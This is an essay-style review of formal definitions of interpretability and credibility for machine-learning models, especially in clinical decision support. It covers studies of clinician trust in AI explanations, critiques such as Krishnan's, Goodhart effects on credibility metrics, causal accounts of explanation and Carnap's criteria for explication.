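Familiar reasons could still improve decisions if they persuaded doctors to accept a conclusion they hadn't reached themselves. For example, a model might disagree with a diagnosis and cite an accepted risk factor that the doctor had overlooked. This is probably the best practical argument for credible models. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* mentions two studies in which explanations became more important when the AI disagreed with the clinician. To test the argument, researchers would have to look only at disagreements and check whether accepted reasons persuaded doctors more often when the model was right than when it was wrong.

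### Reasons in full sentences

Language models can give fluent reasons for wrong answers as easily as for right ones. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, people without experience of AI wrongly switched to its suggestion 73.3 per cent of the time when given a written explanation, compared with 40.2 per cent across all types of explanation. Written explanations worked better for people with experience of AI, who were misled 36.9 per cent of the time and switched to correct suggestions 51.1 per cent of the time. Bar charts misled this group most often, at 59 per cent.

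Expertise in the subject may also help. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* describes experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, in which lay people and primary care physicians saw several kinds of explanation, including some written by language models. With these explanations, lay people deferred more to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its mistakes. Lay people lack the medical knowledge that physicians can check an explanation against, so they can judge little more than whether it sounds reasonable.

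*Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people tended to believe long written explanations that seemed plausible, without checking their accuracy or logic. It suggests showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, on the theory that a sceptical user will read them more critically.

Some evidence suggests that sceptical people check more. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants checked facts with an AI's help and could consult its explanations and the underlying evidence. Those who trusted the AI more used its explanations slightly more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence slightly less often (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These correlations are small, with trust accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in either behaviour, and they don't establish that trust caused people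 to stop checking. But if it did, an explanation that won people's trust could also make them less likely to find its mistakes. Developers who tuned explanations to placate users, as Lipton feared, would then be discouraging them from checking as well as misleading them.

### Can people tell which models are sound?

Clinicians tend to say that explanations matter to them when asked directly. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79 per cent of acute-care clinicians agreed that understanding how an AI produces its outputs increases trust, while only 47 per cent agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. An emergency physician said that even a black box "needs to at least make logical sense". These answers support Wang and colleagues' claim about adoption, but they show only what clinicians believe would influence them.

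Experiments on clinicians' behavior give mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that clinicians with more trust in AI consistently accepted more of its recommendations, and that wrong recommendations made their decisions substantially worse. More experienced clinicians generally trusted AI less, which seems appropriate because they have less to gain from it. But individual clinicians often couldn't reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Explanations often increased trust in very accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, though they sometimes led clinicians to accept wrong advice.

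Some evidence is more encouraging. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. In one, the researchers varied whether the system's recommendations were correct, and clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. But three of the 11 also reported problems such as over-reliance or confirmation bias, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a further review in which explanations could raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending partly on how clear and clinically relevant they were.

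Agreement probably makes people more willing to accept a model, mainly because they object to reasons they recognise as wrong. There is much less evidence that it improves their decisions. None of these experiments compared a credible model in Wang's sense with an equally accurate but less credible one. Nourani and colleagues came closest to separating agreement from reliability by varying the highlights and the accuracy independently, but their participants were students and their images were of pets.

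People may be better at finding a bad reason when they can look for it themselves. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students query the bail model interactively, for instance to check how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted it, compared with 88 per cent of those who had seen the imitation that made the model look best. Six people are too few to be sure of this, and they could ask about race only because they already suspected it might be a problem. The clinicians in Jabbour's study might not have thought to ask about bone density.

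## Should interpretability and credibility be defined formally at all?

Some critics think formal definitions of interpretability and credibility are impossible, unnecessary or even harmful. Most of the law students who questioned the bail model directly came to distrust it without a formal definition of either property.

### One definition for everyone

Rudin doubts that a single definition of interpretability can cover every field. Sparsity, for example, is useful in some domains but not in others. People can keep only about seven things in mind at once, so a model with few features is often easier to follow when each feature means something, as in a table of patient data. But a model that classified photographs from ten pixels would also be sparse, and few people could say what those pixels meant. Barbiero and colleagues cite a stronger claim from Murphy's 2023 textbook, that no universal,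 mathematical definition of interpretability exists "and there never will be", though this is a prediction, not a proven result.

One reply is to make the user part of the definition. Salt dissolves in water but hardly at all in oil, so chemists define solubility for a given substance, solvent and temperature. Similarly, Barbiero and colleagues define the class of models that are interpretable for a particular user. They treat sparsity as one way to keep the relevant information in a few variables, not as part of the definition, so the definition stays the same whether or not sparsity helps in a given field.

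This gives the definition the same form everywhere, but its verdicts depend on the user. "Is this model interpretable?" is incomplete without a user, just as "Is it soluble?" is incomplete without a solvent. Specifying the user may not be enough either. Barbiero and colleagues always give the user the task of predicting the outputs, but a rejected borrower may want to know what to change, and a judge may want to know whether the decision was lawful. Dhurandhar's δ-interpretability includes the task as well. Each addition lets the definition fit more situations but requires more information before it can give a verdict.

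Some comparisons might still hold for everyone. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from three rules about age, sex and past offences, and reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Even if COMPAS were public, hardly any reader would find its output easier to predict than that of the three rules. If one model is easier to predict than another for every group that researchers test, they can reasonably call it more interpretable without specifying a reader. For other pairs, such as a decision tree and a linear model, the answer may depend on who is reading, in which case there is no general ranking.

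### Can we do without the concept?

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) disputes the common view that machine learning has a black-box problem. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can assess whether a technical property defines it. Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, which they can often pursue directly. When people treat interpretability as the goal, they mistake one possible solution for the problem and overlook other solutions.

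A company that fears its hiring model discriminates against women could compare the model's error rates for men and women, or change the sex on otherwise identical applications and see whether the scores change. Neither test requires anyone to understand how the model calculates its scores. Trust can also come from experience. *Trust in AI* (2022) describes heart patients who check their pulse after getting a pacemaker and gradually learn to rely on the pacemaker. People also bet on chess experts whose thinking they can't follow.

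Understanding a model's calculation may not give people what they want. Pedeferri (2021) summarizes Krishnan's distinction between causes and justifications. If you ask someone why they gave an answer, you want their justification, not an account of how their neurons fired. Likewise, a complete account of how a signal passed through a neural network would not show a loan applicant that the bank was right to refuse them.

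Krishnan's argument applies at least as well to credibility. A hospital that wants a model to work at other sites can test it on patients from those sites, and a hospital that wants doctors to use the model can count how often they do. A model's agreement with a list of known features is only indirect evidence that it will work at other sites or that doctors will use it.

The main weakness of direct tests is that someone has to know what to test for. The pneumonia team worried mainly about patterns that nobody had spotted. Rudin describes how readable models helped with a similar problem in a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Interpreting the results led to larger gains because it exposed problems in the dataset and false assumptions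 about how the data had arisen. The team could hardly have written a test for each of these in advance.

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, also think Krishnan's conclusion comes "too quick". They suggest that interpretability might be valuable in itself, because understanding is one of the aims of science. They admit that this argument is incomplete, since scientists want to understand things worth studying and a model may not be one of them. They also suggest that interpretability may be an all-purpose means, like money, which is useful for many ends. This second argument seems better, and it fits the grid project. But it supports keeping the concept more than it supports defining it formally, since people used money long before economists defined it.

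Krishnan doesn't insist on giving up the concept either. Pedeferri quotes Krishnan as saying that the paper makes no "decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

### Judging by decisions

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, share Krishnan's concern with ends, but want to reform interpretability research instead of replacing it. They call research actionable if its insights about a model guide actions toward some goal outside interpretability. An action is a decision that people would not have made without the insight. They rate research by how precisely it specifies the action and how good the evidence is that the action works.

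The pneumonia team's decision to give up its neural networks does well on the first of these, because the team acted on a specific rule and might well have used the networks otherwise. The evidence that this was the better choice is weaker, because it rests on a medical argument rather than a trial.

Orgad and colleagues also object to comparing interpretability methods only with each other, which they call "grading on a curve". They argue that a method for changing a language model's behaviour should have to beat simpler approaches, such as rewording the prompt or training the model a little more. They cite the AxBench benchmark, where the simpler approaches often won. *EIS II*, a forum post, warns that the clever solution can be harder and more likely to fail. But some methods have passed this kind of test. Orgad and colleagues report that robotics researchers identified harmful training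 demonstrations and got state-of-the-art results with only 33 per cent of the original data.

An advantage of this standard is that a hospital or a regulator can see what it gained. However, the standard applies to research, not models, so a regulator can't use it to judge whether a particular model is interpretable. It may also undervalue work whose benefits come late. David Bau defends curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues, who cite him, agree that such work is necessary and don't ask every paper to produce a decision immediately.

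### When the measure becomes the goal

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Credibility is especially vulnerable to this because developers can increase agreement with experts without improving the model, or even without changing any of its predictions.

Suppose a linear model has two features. Age is known and has a weight of 0.05 per year, while an unfamiliar feature has a weight of 0.4. Age ranks second, so the average precision that Wang and colleagues used to measure credibility is 0.5. If the developer records age in decades instead, its weight becomes 0.5. Age then ranks first and average precision rises to 1, but every patient gets the same prediction.

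Putting all the features on a common scale closes this loophole, but others are harder to close. A developer could get the experts to lengthen the list, or train a neural network so that its saliency maps highlight the right places.

The definitions of interpretability have loopholes too. A model that always gives the same answer is perfectly predictable, and a linear model with a million features is easy for a computer to explain. But if the test is how well real readers predict a model on new cases chosen by someone else, a developer can do well only by producing something those readers can predict. That measure is very close to interpretability itself. A list of known features is much further from what a hospital wants, which is a model that works.

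Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a related failure, in which researchers often optimise a measure such as faithfulness without checking whether it helps anyone do a task. This produces metrics that are "mathematically precise but practically meaningless". They propose treating each automatic measure as a hypothesis to test. For example, before a hospital used sparsity to choose between models, researchers would check that doctors there made better decisions with sparser ones. Leaving the measure out of training also helps, so that a good score isn't merely the result of optimising it.

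Avoiding formal definitions would not solve the problem, because developers could still aim for users' approval, which is what Lipton feared. Approval is at least as easy to win dishonestly as a good score on a formal measure, and the loopholes are harder to find because nobody has written down what earns approval. Average precision has a written definition, so anyone can work out on paper what happens to it when the units change.

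### Exact about something else

A formal definition can also replace the original question with an easier one. *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP* (Gautam, 2025) describes a course that teaches students to separate defining an abstract concept from building a measure of it. Gautam cites earlier criticism that proposed methods for measuring bias in language technology were "poorly matched to their motivation".

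Definitions of interpretability have had the same problem. Pan and Zhang measured agreement between a person and a model, though most people would want to know whether the person understands the model. Barceló and colleagues measured computational effort. They called their property c-interpretability to avoid confusion, but a reader who remembers only that decision trees "are provably more interpretable than neural networks" will probably take this as a fact about people.

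Zhong stays closer to the original question by defining interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive "a meaningful understanding" from something, such as a model. What counts as meaningful depends on the observer's task and background, and Zhong states that the definition is not a measurement scale. The definition can't settle a disagreement about whether a particular model is interpretable.

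### Does the world fix the right explanation?

Karimi (2026) argues in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* that there is a correct answer to check explanations against, though many researchers blame the field's disagreements on the lack of one. In Karimi's view, the correct answer comes from the system's true causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on its causes and how outside influences vary. Anyone with this model could work out what we should observe, what would happen if someone changed a variable, and what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment.

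Karimi sorts requests for explanation into six questions: two about the data, two about how the model works and two about individual decisions. An answer is accurate and complete if it matches what the true causal model implies. Karimi proves that under standard assumptions, such as no unmeasured common causes, the true causal model is enough to answer all six questions. Karimi also proves that any other causal model gets at least one of them wrong.

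The second theorem adds less than it seems to, because its proof assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. If one model is true, it follows almost immediately that the other gives at least one wrong answer. Karimi denies that the result is a tautology and presents it as an ideal, like the best possible classifier in statistics, which researchers try to approximate but rarely have.

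The approach does help to separate questions that people confuse, such as why the pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low risk and why those patients died less often. The first is about the model's weights and the second is about the patients and their care, so an answer to one could be right while an answer to the other was wrong.

But the true explanation may be one that nobody can understand. Researchers already have the complete causal model of a neural network's own calculation, since they can inspect every weight and step. Karimi accepts that people can't follow billions of small steps and that someone has to group them into larger concepts. Karimi also accepts that no choice of concepts is correct for everyone, and that the amount of causal detail people need depends on their aims. The definition therefore has to take the user into account, because a causal model can show whether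 an explanation is true, which matters for faithfulness, but not whether a doctor can follow it.

Causal models of the world outside the network are also hard to find. Karimi notes that the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Even with unlimited observations, several causal models may fit equally well unless researchers can run experiments.

### What exactness makes possible

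Moshkovitz and colleagues found formal definitions in few recent papers. They want researchers to tie each definition to a purpose, such as debugging a model or supporting a decision. Researchers should also state what is being explained and to whom, and make claims that an experiment could prove wrong. For example, a trial could refute the claim that radiologists who see these maps miss fewer tumours, but "these maps increase trust" is too vague to test.

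One objection to formal definitions is that good methods often come before theory, as happened in deep learning. One reply is that progress in deep learning was clear because predictions kept improving on shared tests. Work on explanations has no such sign of progress, so more methods may only add to the confusion. Even faithfulness has several competing tests, and a method can pass one and fail another.

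Mistakes are also easier to find in an exact definition. For example, anyone who applies the conditions of the 2018 definition of credibility can see that it would accept the asthma rule. If Wang and colleagues had merely said that a credible model "makes sense to doctors", nobody would have found the fault, because that phrase seems to exclude the asthma rule but gives no way to check.

### Carnap's four tests

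The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of a vague concept by an exact one "explication". In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he proposed that the new concept should be exact, fruitful, simple and similar to the old one. A fruitful concept lets people state many general laws or theorems. Simplicity matters least, so the concept should be only as simple as the other three requirements allow.

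Carnap allowed a new concept to differ somewhat from the everyday one it replaces. In everyday speech, "fish" once covered whales, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes them because it allowed more general statements about animals. By this standard, a definition may depart somewhat from the ordinary meaning if people know about the change and gain enough from it. This also weakens Krishnan's point that nobody can assess a formal definition without an adequate account of the concept. Carnap's tests require only evidence that the new concept is useful and agreement on some clear cases, such as that three short rules are easier to understand than a large neural network.

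The scores below run from 0 to 3 and are rough judgements. Another reader might change several of them by a point. The third column concerns credibility, so its similarity score measures how closely the definition matches what doctors find credible, rather than what they can understand.

| Test | Prediction by a user | Computational cost | Agreement with known features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 2 | 1 | 1 |
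| Exactness | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Fruitfulness | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Simplicity | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Defining interpretability by whether a user can predict the model's outputs comes closest to the ordinary idea of following a model. But people can understand something important without being able to predict the outputs, as the pneumonia team did when it read one rule out of hundreds. Defining interpretability by the amount of computation required fits the common belief that trees are easier to understand than neural networks, but it also counts the million-feature model as easy. Defining credibility by agreement with known features correctly rules out the model that predicts deaths from chaplains' visits, but it accepts the asthma rule, one of the clearest examples of a rule that isn't credible.

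The definition based on computational complexity is the most exact, since anyone who accepts the proofs and the usual assumptions about complexity must accept the ranking. Two researchers should get similar results from a prediction test, apart from chance, if they first agree on the readers, the time limit and the test cases. The 2018 definition leaves more unspecified because it sets no cut-offs for correlation and sparsity.

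Each definition has been fruitful in a different way. By testing how well people predict a model's output separately from how well they catch its errors, researchers found with the flat-price model that the two can conflict. Defining interpretability by the amount of computation required has led to many theorems. This definition would score 3 if interpretability were purely mathematical, but none of the theorems is about people. The work on credibility led to the EYE penalty and to image models that stayed accurate when researchers removed a shortcut, but researchers have not yet shown that doctors use credible models more.

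A prediction test is simple because it needs only a count of correct answers, though the later versions with several symmetries are much more complicated. Checking weights against a list is also fairly simple, but a criterion based on the amount of computation required takes some knowledge of complexity theory even to state.

Adding up the columns would be a mistake, because the tests don't matter equally and credibility is not a competing definition of interpretability. The scores are more useful for finding what to improve in each definition. Adding the direction of each effect would bring the definition of credibility closer to what doctors mean and keep it almost as simple. Stating the missing cut-offs would make it more exact. A prediction test is harder to improve, because researchers have to recruit the right readers for each new use. Computational cost may have the least room for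 improvement, since adding a human reader would turn it into a different definition.
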